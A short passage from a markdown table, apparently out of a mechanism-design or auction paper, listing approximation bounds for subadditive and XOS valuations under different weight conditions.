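| Subadditive | Equal | A constant | 2 |
| XOS or subadditive | Any | A constant times $\Gamma(w)$, at most of order $\sqrt n$ | A constant times $\Gamma(w)/\sqrt{\ln n}$ |
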